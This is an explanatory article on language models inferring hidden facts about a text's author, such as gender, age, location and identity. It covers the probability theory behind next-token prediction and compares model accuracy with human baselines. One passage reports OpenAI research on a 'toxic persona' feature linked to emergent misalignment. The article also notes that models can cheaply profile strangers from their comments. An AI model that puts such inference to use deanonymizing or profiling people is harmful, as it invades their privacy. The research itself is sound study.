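# How well language models infer hidden facts about a text's author, and what this shows about training by prediction

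## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often work out facts about a writer that the text does not state. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, invented to protect real people but modelled closely on comments from the discussion site Reddit. Someone complains about a "nasty intersection" on the way to work, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment mentions no city or country, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, placed the writer in Melbourne, giving as its reason that drivers make hook turns particularly there. This is a good reason, because at certain intersections in central Melbourne a driver turning right must first pull over to the left to keep out of the way of trams, as the motoring article *Why Oscar Piastri is scared to drive in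 Melbourne* explains.

A reader from Melbourne would have made the inference immediately, but most others would have needed to look the phrase up. Whether GPT-4 did better than "people" on this comment therefore depends on which people it is compared with and whether they could use a search engine.

*Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (Gwern, 2025) uses the informal name "truesight" for a model's capacity to infer hidden facts about whatever produced a text, especially its author. (SAEs are sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into simpler features.) These facts include the author's age, nationality, sex and, for well-published writers, sometimes name. Much of the interest in truesight comes from a larger argument that people can build on it. The argument is that language models infer facts about authors better than people do, and that they learned to do this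 by predicting text, so training by prediction rewards a model for understanding the people behind the text beyond the human level.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) supports the first sentence, calling models "strongly superhuman" at telling an author's gender from a writing sample. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the second by arguing that who is writing is the strongest clue to which words come next, so a model has to learn about writers to predict well. The third sentence matters most because, if it holds, the skill of the people who wrote the training text does not limit what a model can learn from it.

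Each of the three sentences could be false for a different reason. The first depends on how well people do at the same task, which researchers have measured less often and less carefully than one might expect. The second is false if the skill came from a later stage of training. The third could be false even if the other two were true, since a model might beat people at guessing authors' genders without understanding anyone very deeply.

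### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of university teaching notes, writes this as P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, … wₙ₋₁), the probability of the nth token given all the tokens before it.

Next-token prediction is the training task of getting these probabilities right. Developers collect an enormous amount of existing text and run the model on the opening of a document to get its probabilities for the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the token that actually followed would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over the whole collection, with no separate step for identifying the writer's age or home town.

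The penalty that drives the adjustments is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit. At one eighth it is 3 bits, at one thousandth it is about 10, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. A model can lower its average loss by using grammar and facts about the world, and also by guessing well about who is writing, wherever those guesses help it predict the next token.

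Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls this first phase pre-training. In *The persona selection model*, it uses the term base model only for a model that has had no training beyond this phase. A base model continues documents. To get an assistant that answers questions, developers add post-training, in which people write example answers or pick the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that scores well. This can require a lot of human input. Wen and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 chat models, whose post-training used nearly 30,000 example answers and 3 million human judgments about which answer was better.

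This matters for the second sentence of the claim because GPT-4 had gone through both phases when it answered "Melbourne", so its answer is evidence about their combined effect. Post-training may have helped, for instance by teaching the model to set out its clues before guessing, but it may also have hurt. *Truesight* raises the possibility that assistants learn in post-training that it is rude to announce a stranger's demographics, so a model could have a good guess and not give it. A low score from an assistant is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model lacks the skill, and a high score doesn't establish that prediction alone produced it. Tests on base models come closest to separating the effects of the two phases.

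### Traits, names and answer keys

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a text's author, such as age, income or location, whether or not the text states it. Staab and colleagues define the task's input as a text t by a user u, and its output as a set of attribute-value pairs, such as (location, Melbourne). Authorship attribution means naming the individual who wrote the text.

Naming a text's author generally requires a model to have read that person's other work, while inferring facts about the author does not. To place the hook-turn writer, a model needs to have read about Melbourne, but it does not need to have read anything by that writer, who is invented. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name an author from a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2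 named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, where random guessing would have scored close to zero. In the same study, another strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not correctly attribute any of 91 stories by writers it did not know. Because naming depends on memory of particular people as well as skill at reading, results about naming have to be counted separately from results about gender or age.

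The tasks also differ in how many answers are possible. Random guessing gets gender right half the time when the texts are split evenly between men and women, but it picks the right author from a list of five only 20% of the time. An accuracy of 55% is therefore weak for gender, respectable for five candidate authors, and remarkable when there is no list of candidates.

To score guesses about an author, researchers need ground truth, the answers they check the guesses against. The source varies and limits what they can conclude from a score. Wen and colleagues used blog posts whose writers had reported their own gender. Self-reports can be false, but they do not depend on anyone's ability to infer gender from the text. Desai and colleagues had more reliable ground truth for the ICML reviews, because one of them had been the conference's program co-chair and could check each guess against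 its files.

In a study by Staab and colleagues, two of the researchers read several hundred Reddit profiles and labelled each user's age, location and other traits as they judged them. GPT-4's first guess matched these labels 85.5% of the time. That is high agreement with two careful readers, but no model can outscore them, because the test treats their judgments as correct. If a labeller was wrong and GPT-4 was right, the test would count GPT-4's answer as an error.

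Labels can be even weaker. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how models misjudge authors' ages, points out that earlier work on demographic inference relied on self-reports or on labels inferred by another model. When a model supplied the labels, a good score may mean only that the two models tend to make the same guesses.

### What "better than people" can mean

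A human baseline is the measured accuracy of people on the same task. It is not much use without a description of who the readers were, how much text they saw, and what aids they had. "Better than people" can mean at least four things, depending on these details.

The weakest standard is to do better than the average single reader. Wen and colleagues showed pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. Five recruited annotators labelled 100 test items and were right 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. A pretrained model reached 80% after the team tuned it on labels it had generated itself. With only 100 items, the human figure is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, which is not enough to close the gap. So the model beat readers of this sort, who were not far above chance.

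The amount of text can reverse such a result. In *Bleaching Text* (2018), Dutch speakers guessed the gender of Twitter users who wrote in Dutch. Models trained for the task on the words in the tweets beat the average of three human readers when given 200 tweets per user. When the readers did not know the language, they did better than those word-based models.

A majority vote among several readers is a harder standard to beat than one reader. If each reader has a 60% chance of being right and readers make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of five will be right about 68% of the time, and a vote of seventeen about 80%. Real readers share stereotypes, so they often make the same mistakes and voting helps less. Even so, a model that beats one reader by twenty percentage points may beat a majority vote by much less. Votes can also be inconclusive. In *The Effects of Gender Signals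 and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020), three volunteers judged the gender of 300 reviewers by majority vote and could not agree on 55. The human score depends heavily on whether those 55 are counted as errors, counted as half right, or left out.

The next reader to compare with the model is an expert with time and a search engine. The two labellers at ETH Zurich, where Staab and colleagues worked, are a fair example. They could see which Reddit forum each comment came from, which GPT-4 could not, and they could search the web for the hardest cases. Such an expert could solve the hook-turn comment in under a minute. Beating this expert would be much stronger evidence than beating a passer-by, because it would rule out the explanation that the model had merely read about more places.

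The term "expert" needs some care, because knowing a field is different from being practised at the task. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports a test on twenty graduate researchers in machine learning and related fields. Each saw the titles and abstracts of five papers and assigned probabilities to five possible authors for each paper. They ranked the true author first in only 11% of cases, below the 20% expected by chance. The paper attributes this to participants spreading their probabilities over several plausible names. The low score may reflect how little information a title and abstract give, or how the test counted near-ties, as much as any limit on human judgment.

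The last meaning is that a model does better than any one person across the whole range of authors. Nearly every writer has someone who would do very well, such as a sister, an old colleague or a neighbour, but no one person could do this for every writer. The ICML reviews came from 3,342 different reviewers. Each probably has a co-author who would recognise their style, but it is hard to imagine a reader who would recognise them all. Models plausibly have their clearest advantage here, since they have read far more than any person could. But a model could have this advantage and still read each writer less well than the right human would. The advantage therefore supports the claim about understanding people "beyond the point that humans reach" only if that phrase means covering more people, rather than understanding any one of them better.

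Much of what is called truesight can't be placed on this scale. The *'truesight (stylometry)' directory*, a bibliography on Gwern's website, lists items with titles such as "Claude-4.7-Opus Can Truesight Linch", alongside a smaller number of formal studies. *Truesight* concedes that most of the evidence is anecdotal. A striking success shows that a model can infer a hidden fact about an author, but not how often such inferences fail or what a person would have inferred from the same paragraph. The experiments in the following sections counted both successes and failures, and each is evidence only for the human comparison that its researchers made.

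Speed and cost are separate from all four comparisons because they don't show whether a model can infer anything from a comment that a patient human reader would miss. Staab and colleagues estimate that their own labelling took 112 hours, or about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, with eight requests running in parallel. This may be the paper's most important result for privacy, since someone who could never have paid people to read thousands of strangers' comments can afford to have a model do it.

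## Why predicting the next word rewards knowing the author

A model that works out who is writing gets a lower loss in next-token training, even though it isn't explicitly trained to identify authors. Basic probability theory is enough to calculate how much lower.

### The ideal predictor as a mixture

Suppose that every text comes from one of several types of author, and call a type a. A type can be as broad as "teenagers" or as narrow as a single person. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, allows for both when it describes a model's writing style as a mixture, with one style per author or one per demographic group. The best possible predictor gives the next token this probability:

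P(next | text so far) = Σₐ P(a | text so far) × P(next | a, text so far)

The last factor is the probability of the token if the author is of type a, and the factor before it is the probability that the author is of type a, given the text so far. The sum over all types is therefore an average of the token's probability under each type, weighted by how probable that type is. Suppose a text has a 70% chance of being by a British author and a 30% chance of being by an American, and that 95% of British writers but only 2% of Americans would write "colour" next. The ideal predictor gives "colour" a probability of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.67.

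When the next token arrives, Bayes' rule updates the weights:

new P(a) = old P(a) × P(token | a, text so far) / P(token | text so far)

If the token is "colour", the probability that the writer is British rises from 70% to 0.7 × 0.95 / 0.671, or about 99%. The divisor is the probability of "colour" under the mixture, so a type of writer becomes more probable whenever the token is more likely under that type than under the mixture. Each token is therefore both a prediction target and a clue to later tokens.

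These two formulas are theorems of probability, and they hold however we divide authors into types. They imply that a network with the lowest possible loss must output the same probabilities as the mixture, but they don't determine how it computes them. Researchers use probes to investigate whether trained networks contain anything like the mixture's weights.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) used this kind of reasoning to explain how models learn a task from a few examples. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) applied it to authors, with a toy experiment. A small network learned to predict an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents, each by one of three types of author with different beliefs. Of the documents the network then generated, 31% fitted the first type's beliefs, 33% fitted the second's, and 36% fitted only the third's.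 If the network had drawn a new author for each statement, its documents would seldom have stayed consistent to the end.

### What inference is worth: an example in bits

Suppose two types of writer are equally common. Each writes a text with 100 places where either of two wordings would fit, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". One type picks the first wording with probability 0.9 and the other type picks it with probability 0.1, independently each time. We count only the loss on these 100 choices.

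A predictor that never infers the writer's type has to treat both variants as equally likely, because they are equally common across all writers. Its loss is 1 bit per choice, or 100 bits for the whole text.

A predictor given the writer's type from the start assigns a probability of 0.9 to the writer's favourite variant. It loses 0.15 bits nine times out of ten and 3.32 bits one time in ten. This averages 0.469 bits per choice, or 46.9 bits for the text.

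The ideal predictor has to infer the type from the writer's choices. Its loss on the first choice is 1 bit, as before. If the writer picks the first variant, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first type to 90%, so the predictor gives the first variant a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 at the next choice. A second pick of the first variant raises these probabilities to 98.8% and 0.89, while a pick of the second variant returns both to 50%. Each choice multiplies or divides the odds of the first type by nine, so if nine of the first ten choices are typical of the writer's type, the odds in favor of that type are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to one.

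The ideal predictor's average loss falls from 1 bit on the first choice to 0.68 on the second and 0.59 on the third, then approaches 0.469. Compared with the predictor given the type at the start, it loses an extra 0.53 bits, then 0.21, then 0.12, and these extra losses never add up to more than 1 bit. The ideal predictor's total loss is therefore at most 47.9 bits.

So inferring the writer's type saves the predictor about 52 bits. Knowing the type in advance would save at most one more, because the writer's first few choices reveal it.

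### Why the label is worth so little

The one-bit ceiling is a case of a general bound, and the proof is short. Take any text x by an author of type a. The mixture gives the whole text a probability P(x), which is a sum with one term for each type. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true type, P(a) × P(x | a). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

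−log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x | a) + log₂(1/P(a))

The left side is the ideal predictor's total loss on the text, because the token probabilities multiply to give the text's probability, so the token losses add. The first term on the right is the loss of a predictor that is given the type. Without the type, the loss is therefore higher by at most log₂(1/P(a)) bits. For two equally common types, this limit is 1 bit, and it holds for every text as well as on average.

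Let A be an attribute of the author and X the text. Without A, an ideal predictor's average loss is the entropy H(X), which measures how uncertain the text is. With A, it is H(X | A), the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Knowing A therefore reduces the average loss by H(X) − H(X | A), which is the definition of the mutual information I(A;X). Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(A) − H(A | X), the amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the attribute on average. Since H(A | X) can't be negative, I(A;X) is at most H(A).

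These ceilings are low. Knowing which of two equally common genders the author has saves a predictor at most 1 bit per text, and knowing which of eight equally common age bands the author is in saves at most 3. Knowing exactly who the author is, out of eight billion people, saves no more than about 33 bits, however long the text is. But this limit holds only for a predictor that already knows how each of those people writes. A real model doesn't, so a stack of the author's old letters gives it far more information than the author's identity alone.

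The saving from inference has no such limit, because it grows with the length of the text. In the example, inference saves nothing on a text with one choice, about 4 bits on a text with ten, 52 with a hundred and 530 with a thousand. Training on long documents therefore rewards inference about authors much more than training on single sentences.

How strongly an attribute shows in the text matters just as much. If the two types picked the first variant with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, even a predictor that knew the type would save only 0.0003 bits per choice. A text would need more than 3,000 such choices for knowing the type to save one bit.

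Inferring rare attributes also reduces the average loss only slightly, though for a different reason. Suppose only one writer in 1,000 prefers the second variant. Inferring that writer's preference saves about 240 bits over 100 choices, after subtracting the 10 or so bits needed to notice it. Averaged over all 1,000 writers, the saving is 0.24 bits per text, compared with 52 when the types were equally common. A model with limited capacity will generally lower its loss more by learning something else. A larger model may eventually learn the rare preference, since a billion texts would include a million by such writers. The loss also keeps rewarding better guesses after they match a human reader's, which is the starting point of AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about prediction and human intelligence.

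### Learning to infer because the label is missing

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model can learn less about authors when developers label the training texts with their source. The researchers generated artificial sentences from 32 grammars. They trained some networks with grammar labels on about half of the sentences, and others with no labels. On new sentences without labels, the two kinds of network had almost identical next-token losses. When labels were available at test time, the networks that had learned to use them did substantially better.

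The team then had the networks complete sentences from their opening tokens. Given five tokens, the networks trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, and those trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the networks trained without labels scored 82% and those trained with full labels scored 83%. The networks that had often received labels in training were much worse at inferring the same information from a few tokens, but they caught up when given more text.

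*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes an extreme case of unlabelled text, in which each training sequence comes from a new artificial language and the model is never shown the grammar. The model can lower its loss only by inferring the language from the tokens so far. Artificial grammars are very different from people, but ordinary training text is also mostly unlabelled. Some web pages have a byline, but few give the writer's age.

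### One network per author

For real authors, the simplest way to test whether knowing the author lowers the loss is to build the second factor of the mixture directly, by training a separate network on each writer. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, did this for eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. For each novelist, they trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on 643,041 tokens of that novelist's writing. They stopped every network at the same training loss, so that none was better trained than the others, and then tested it on a book it had not seen. They repeated this ten times with different samples and unseen books.

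In all ten repetitions, the network trained on each author had the lowest loss on that author's unseen book. Picking the author whose network had the lowest loss, which is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities, was therefore always right. The networks trained on Ruth Plumly Thompson also had a lower loss than those trained on L. Frank Baum on the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under Baum's name but is now credited to Thompson by scholars.

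Some of this could be due to subject matter, since a network trained on *Oz* books will predict another *Oz* book well whoever wrote it. To separate style from subject matter, the team retrained the networks on altered text. With only function words left (words like "the" and "of" that carry little subject matter), the networks reliably distinguished five of the eight authors. With only content words they distinguished six, and with only parts of speech, three. So the authors' habits show even in function words, but less clearly than in the full text.

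Telling eight famous novelists apart is an easy test. In an earlier study, *ALMs*, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024) used fifty candidates at a time. They further trained a separate copy of a pretrained GPT-2 on each candidate's writing, then attributed each text to the candidate whose copy had the lowest loss on it. This identified the right blogger 83.6% of the time and the right news writer 74.9%, where chance is 2%. On the news articles, an older method based on counting short word sequences did slightly better, at 76.7%.

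Huang and colleagues also shortened the test texts, which allows a rough estimate in bits. Their method needed only 40 tokens of a blog to reach 70% accuracy, but 400 tokens of a news article. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects error rates with information, identifying one of fifty equally likely authors with 70% accuracy requires a text to carry at least 3.1 bits of information about who wrote it. By the bound above, this is also the least that an ideal predictor would save by knowing the author in advance. For the blogs, this minimum comes to about 0.08 bits per token over the first 40 tokens. News articles evidently reveal less about their authors per token, as one would expect of edited text. They caution that topics may have helped identify authors in both collections. This hardly matters for prediction, since knowing that a blogger always writes about knitting makes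 their text easier to predict, but it is weak evidence of insight into the blogger.

### Measured gains from knowing the writer

Other researchers have given a single model facts about the writer and measured how much its loss fell. They usually report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

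Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, selected Reddit users who had stated at least two of their age, gender, location and religion. They trained a recurrent network, an older design than today's models, with separate word representations for each group (such as one for young users and one for old). In a second test, they gave each of 100 very active users their own word representations. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, used a model that carried forward a summary of the same person's earlier posts on Facebook or Twitter, without any demographic facts. *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (2017) gave a model six properties of the sentence it was about to predict. These properties describe the text more than the person, which makes the paper a useful comparison.

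| Study | What the model received | Perplexity without | Perplexity with | Bits saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welch and colleagues | Demographics, at least two of four known | 115.8 | 107.7 | 0.10 |
| Welch and colleagues | Demographics, all four known | 112.6 | 109.1 | 0.05 |
| Welch and colleagues | The user's own word representations | 63.94 | 61.69 | 0.05 |
| Soni and colleagues | The user's earlier posts | 48.51 | 26.11 | 0.89 |
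| *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* | Six properties of the sentence | 24.4 | 23.3 | 0.07 |

The 0.89 bits is the most impressive figure and the hardest to interpret. The comparison model learned from single messages, while the new one could draw on up to about 8,000 tokens of history. Earlier posts reveal what kind of person is writing, but they also contain names, running topics and favourite links that a model can reuse. The reported comparison doesn't include a test with an equally long history from a different user, which would have helped to separate these two effects.

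The demographic gains are also puzzling. Gender alone saved 0.08 bits per word. By the bound, knowing gender can save an ideal predictor only about 1 bit per post, so if the average post had more than about a dozen words, the network gained more than an ideal predictor could. Most likely, the label made up for the network's poor ability to infer gender from the text. Part of the gain may also have had little to do with demographics. Location was unknown for 83% of users in the larger group, yet representations split by location saved almost as much as those split by gender. Among the 354 users whose four attributes were all known, the location split saved nothing. The team suggests that which attributes users leave unstated may be informative.

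For the 100 very active users, personal word representations lowered perplexity to 61.69, and demographic ones lowered it to 61.80. In this network, information about the individual improved predictions only slightly more than information about the group.

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured how much earlier text helps models predict the next token. When the context grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, the models' uncertainty about books fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token. That drop reflects plot, subject, names and style as well as anything about the author. The demographic gains are less than a tenth as large, although the models and texts differ too much for an exact ratio. This is evidence against the suggestion in the LessWrong post *Truesight* that the writer's identity is the strongest clue to the next word. These figures are averages, however,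 and *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) found that some tokens depend on personal information about the user much more than others.

An older experiment shows that the gain from knowing the author shrinks as the text goes on, as the bound implies. Rosen-Zvi, Griffiths and colleagues (2012), in *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents*, predicted the words of machine-learning papers with two models, one given the authors' names and one that used only which topics tend to occur together. The model with the names did better when given few words of a paper, but the other overtook it when given more. An ideal predictor would never do worse with the authors' names, but this model tied its predictions for each new paper too closely to its authors' previous work.

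### Forcing the wrong author

These experiments all add information about the author. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern instead proposes corrupting what a model has inferred about the author for itself. The experimenter would first run many texts by one author, on different topics, through a model and use a sparse autoencoder to list the active features. They would discard the features that change with the topic, and the rest would make up the author's "persona". They would then hold author X's persona fixed inside the model while it predicts text by author Y, and measure how much the loss rises. Gwern gives "~0.01 bits per character" as a hypothetical result.

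The experimenter then tells the model true facts about Y, such as age or sex, and checks how much of the damage this repairs. Gwern expects age, sex, location and name to account for most of it, and tens of thousands of subtler attributes to account for the rest.

The rise in loss could overstate how much inference helps, because a wrong belief about the author raises loss more than having no belief does. In the worked example, a predictor stuck with the wrong type loses about 300 bits on the 100 choices. That is some 250 bits more than the ideal predictor loses, but inferring the type saves only 52 bits compared with ignoring it. Forcing an average persona would come closer to measuring the benefit of inference. The experimenter would also need to force Y's own persona on Y's text, to measure how much the intervention itself raises the loss.

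No published study seems to have made this measurement for individual authors. In a similar test, Rosen-Zvi and colleagues used a much simpler model to score 102 papers under each of 2,037 possible authors. With 400 topics, the true author ranked in the top 20 on average. Stropkay and colleagues made a related comparison by testing each novelist's book on networks trained on the other novelists, but a network trained only on Austen lacks far more than information about who wrote the book.

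The nearest experiment on a large model is in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which identified a feature in GPT-4o that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers artificially activated this "toxic persona" feature, the model's loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. So a representation of who is speaking can change the loss in the direction that the mixture formula predicts. But this feature represents a type of character, and the experiment doesn't measure how much inferring a real author lowers the loss.

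In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) used samples of a person's writing to build directions in a model's internal activity, then used those directions to make the model rewrite other text in that person's style. They scored how well the rewrites matched the person's style and preserved the original meaning, but did not measure the model's loss on the person's own text.

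## How well human readers guess an author's gender, age and origin

After reading a few dozen tweets by a stranger, people guess the author's gender correctly about three times in four. Researchers measured this before today's language models existed, using authors whose gender and age they already knew. Their results are the best available baseline for judging whether a model guesses better than people do.

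### Guessing from a few dozen tweets

Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, collected guesses of gender and age through an online game. They picked 200 Dutch Twitter users and showed players 20 to 40 tweets by each, with names changed and links removed. They took the true answers from annotators who had also seen the users' profiles on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. After discarding implausible entries, they had 41,989 guesses, or about 210 per user.

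Players who made at least seven guesses were right about gender 71% of the time. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) that used only individual words was right 69% of the time. The majority guess of all the players was right for 84% of the users. On age, a typical player was off by 5.8 years, the word-based model by 6.1, and the average of all players' guesses by 4.8. These errors look small partly because 121 of the 200 users were under 20.

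Players did not improve as they went on, even though the game revealed the correct answer after every guess, and those who took longer over a guess did no better. But nobody made more than 18 guesses in a session, so we can infer little about the effect of serious training.

Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 2,607 users from their English tweets, with nine raters per user. Single ratings of gender were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority of the nine was right 85.8% of the time. A word-count classifier trained on 11,196 other users was right 82.9% of the time, but it used 100 tweets per user, while each rater saw only 20 of those tweets.

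*Bleaching Text* gives a fairer comparison, because its Dutch readers and its word-based classifier judged the same 20 tweets per user. The readers averaged 70.5% accuracy and the classifier 69.0%, so a single reader and a word-based classifier are about equally accurate on short texts of the same length. The classifier reached 81.0% with 200 tweets per user, but the readers saw only 20.

### Why a crowd beats its members

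Suppose p is the share of readers who guess a particular author's gender correctly. A single reader's accuracy is the average of p over all authors. The accuracy of a majority vote among very many readers is the share of authors for whom p is above one half.

One Twitter user in the Dutch game was a 15-year-old girl who wrote about her girlfriends and used hearts and stretched-out words, and 96% of players guessed that she was female. Only 46% guessed that a 40-year-old woman who joked about politics was female. A 16-year-old boy also used hearts, and 77% of players guessed that he was female. A majority vote is right about the girl and wrong about the other two, so for these three people it does worse than the average player. Voting helps overall because, for most authors, most players guess correctly.

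Raters share mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining their votes. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of nine raters as accurate as those of Flekova and colleagues would be right 96% of the time. The actual vote was right 85.8% of the time, about what three independent raters would achieve. Most of the improvement came with the third vote, and votes after the fifth added almost nothing.

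For age, a standard formula gives the correlation between the true ages and the average guess of k raters:

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Here r is the correlation between one rater's guesses and the true ages (1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none), and ρ is the correlation between two raters' guesses about the same authors. Flekova and colleagues measured r as 0.416 and ρ as 0.367. For nine raters the formula gives 0.63, which is also what they found. As the number of raters grows, the result approaches a limit of r/√ρ, or 0.69, because averaging cancels only the errors that raters don't share.

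### Stereotypes, and authors who mislead everyone

Many of the shared errors come from stereotypes. Flekova and colleagues looked for groups of words that influenced raters' guesses more than was justified. Words about sport, politics, business and technology led raters to guess that the author was a man, and words about feelings, shopping, housework and beauty led them to guess a woman. All of these associations were correct in direction, but raters overestimated their strength.

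Some of the cues raters used to guess age were worse. Raters took talk of golf as a sign of an older writer, although its correlation with actual age was too weak to distinguish from zero. They also associated angry words with youth, but such words had essentially no relation to age.

In both studies, people underestimated the ages of older users. Nguyen and colleagues found that this began with users in their late twenties and increased with age. They suggest that people between 30 and 55 are under the most pressure at work to write in standard language, which leaves fewer clues for telling a 35-year-old writer from a 50-year-old.

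A word-count classifier learns how much weight to give each word from texts by authors of known gender, so its errors partly differ from those of human readers. In the American study, raters more often mistook men for women, while the classifier more often mistook women for men. A simple combination of the two reached 87.7%, better than either alone. In the Dutch game, the majority of players misjudged 32 users, and the classifier, though much less accurate overall, was right about 11 of them.

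The crowd and the classifier both misjudged the remaining 21 of the 200 Dutch users, or 10.5%. The boy with the hearts talked mostly with female friends on Twitter and may have picked up their style. Nguyen and colleagues argue from such cases that a text shows the identity a writer presents, which need not match the sex or birth date on record. If so, no reader could get every author right from text alone. This is plausible, but a better reader might notice clues that the crowd missed, so the crowd's 84% isn't an established upper limit.

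Language models can misjudge the same kind of author. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* gave six models three short exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its writer. The 17-year-old had written the most formal one. DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults in 90% of trials, while Claude Fable 5 got it right in 33 of 36. When the models estimated the age without a list of options, even the best came within three years only a third of the time. The test had no human readers and used only three texts, chosen because they go against the stereotype, so it shows that the error exists but not how common it is.

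### Human scores that are easy to misread

Burger, Henderson and colleagues (2011), in *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, reported that their classifier beat "almost all humans". They took users' genders from blog profiles linked to their Twitter accounts, then had five Mechanical Turk workers judge each of 18,380 users. The workers' individual answers were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 54.9% for answering "female" every time. Taking the majority answer for each user raised accuracy to 65.7%. The classifier, which used short sequences of letters and words, was right 75.5% of the time. Of the 130 workers who gave at least 100 answers, fewer than 5% were more accurate than the classifier.

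However, the workers were apparently at a disadvantage because some of the users tweeted in languages other than English. About a third of users in the wider dataset did, and the team apparently did not leave them out, since it collected 91,900 answers, exactly five for every user in the sample. In *Bleaching Text*, readers who did not know the language of the tweets guessed correctly about 60% of the time, perhaps by using clues such as emoji and punctuation. If the workers had scored 75.7% on English and 60% on everything else, their overall score would have been about 70%.

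Carelessness probably explains much of the remaining gap. The average worker scored 68.7%, but those with 100 or more answers averaged 62.2%, which suggests that some of the busiest were answering without reading carefully. Flekova and colleagues drew their users from the same collection, kept only English tweets, and excluded raters who twice missed an answer stated in the tweets. With those changes, the accuracy of single ratings rose from 60.4% to 75.7%. The earlier result therefore reflects how the team recruited and checked its readers more than the limits of human judgment.

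*The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* also concludes that machines are better than people at this task. Its three volunteers scored 68% on Amazon reviews if the 55 ties count as errors, 77% if they count as half right and 83% if they are excluded. The paper's neural network scored 75.2% on single reviews, so it beat the volunteers only if ties count as errors. The paper also reports that the network had predicted the sampled cases correctly with high probability, which would make the sample unfair to the volunteers.

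When these volunteers answered "definitely male" or "definitely female", they were right in 52 of 53 cases. Anyone allowed to skip the difficult cases can score very well. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was 86–96% accurate when it guessed the gender of student essay writers, but it guessed for only about 4–13% of the essays. That accuracy isn't comparable with the 75.7% achieved by raters who had to answer every time.

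Here is how the gender results compare. All figures are percentages.

| Study | Text per author | Single reader | Majority vote | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 20 to 40 tweets | 71 | 84 (about 210 guesses) | 69 |
| Flekova and colleagues | 20 tweets; classifier 100 | 75.7 | 85.8 (nine raters) | 82.9 |
| *Bleaching Text* | 20 tweets | 70.5 | not reported | 69.0 |
| Burger and colleagues | all collected tweets, often about 20 | 60.4 | 65.7 (five workers) | 75.5 |
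| *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* | one review | not reported | 68 to 83 (three volunteers) | 75.2 |

Wen and colleagues report a score of 60% for their five annotators on blog posts. This is low compared with the human scores in the table, although the texts and the task were different.

People may also fail to notice that a text reveals anything about its author. In *Beyond PII* (personally identifiable information), Wang and Feamster (2026) surveyed 240 Americans, who did only "a little better than chance" at judging which personal facts a text would reveal. In the test, which Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) describe more fully, each participant read four short comments that a language model had written in the role of an invented person. For each comment, they rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes, such as age,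 income and occupation. Only one of the eight counted as inferable. Participants rated that attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, against 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

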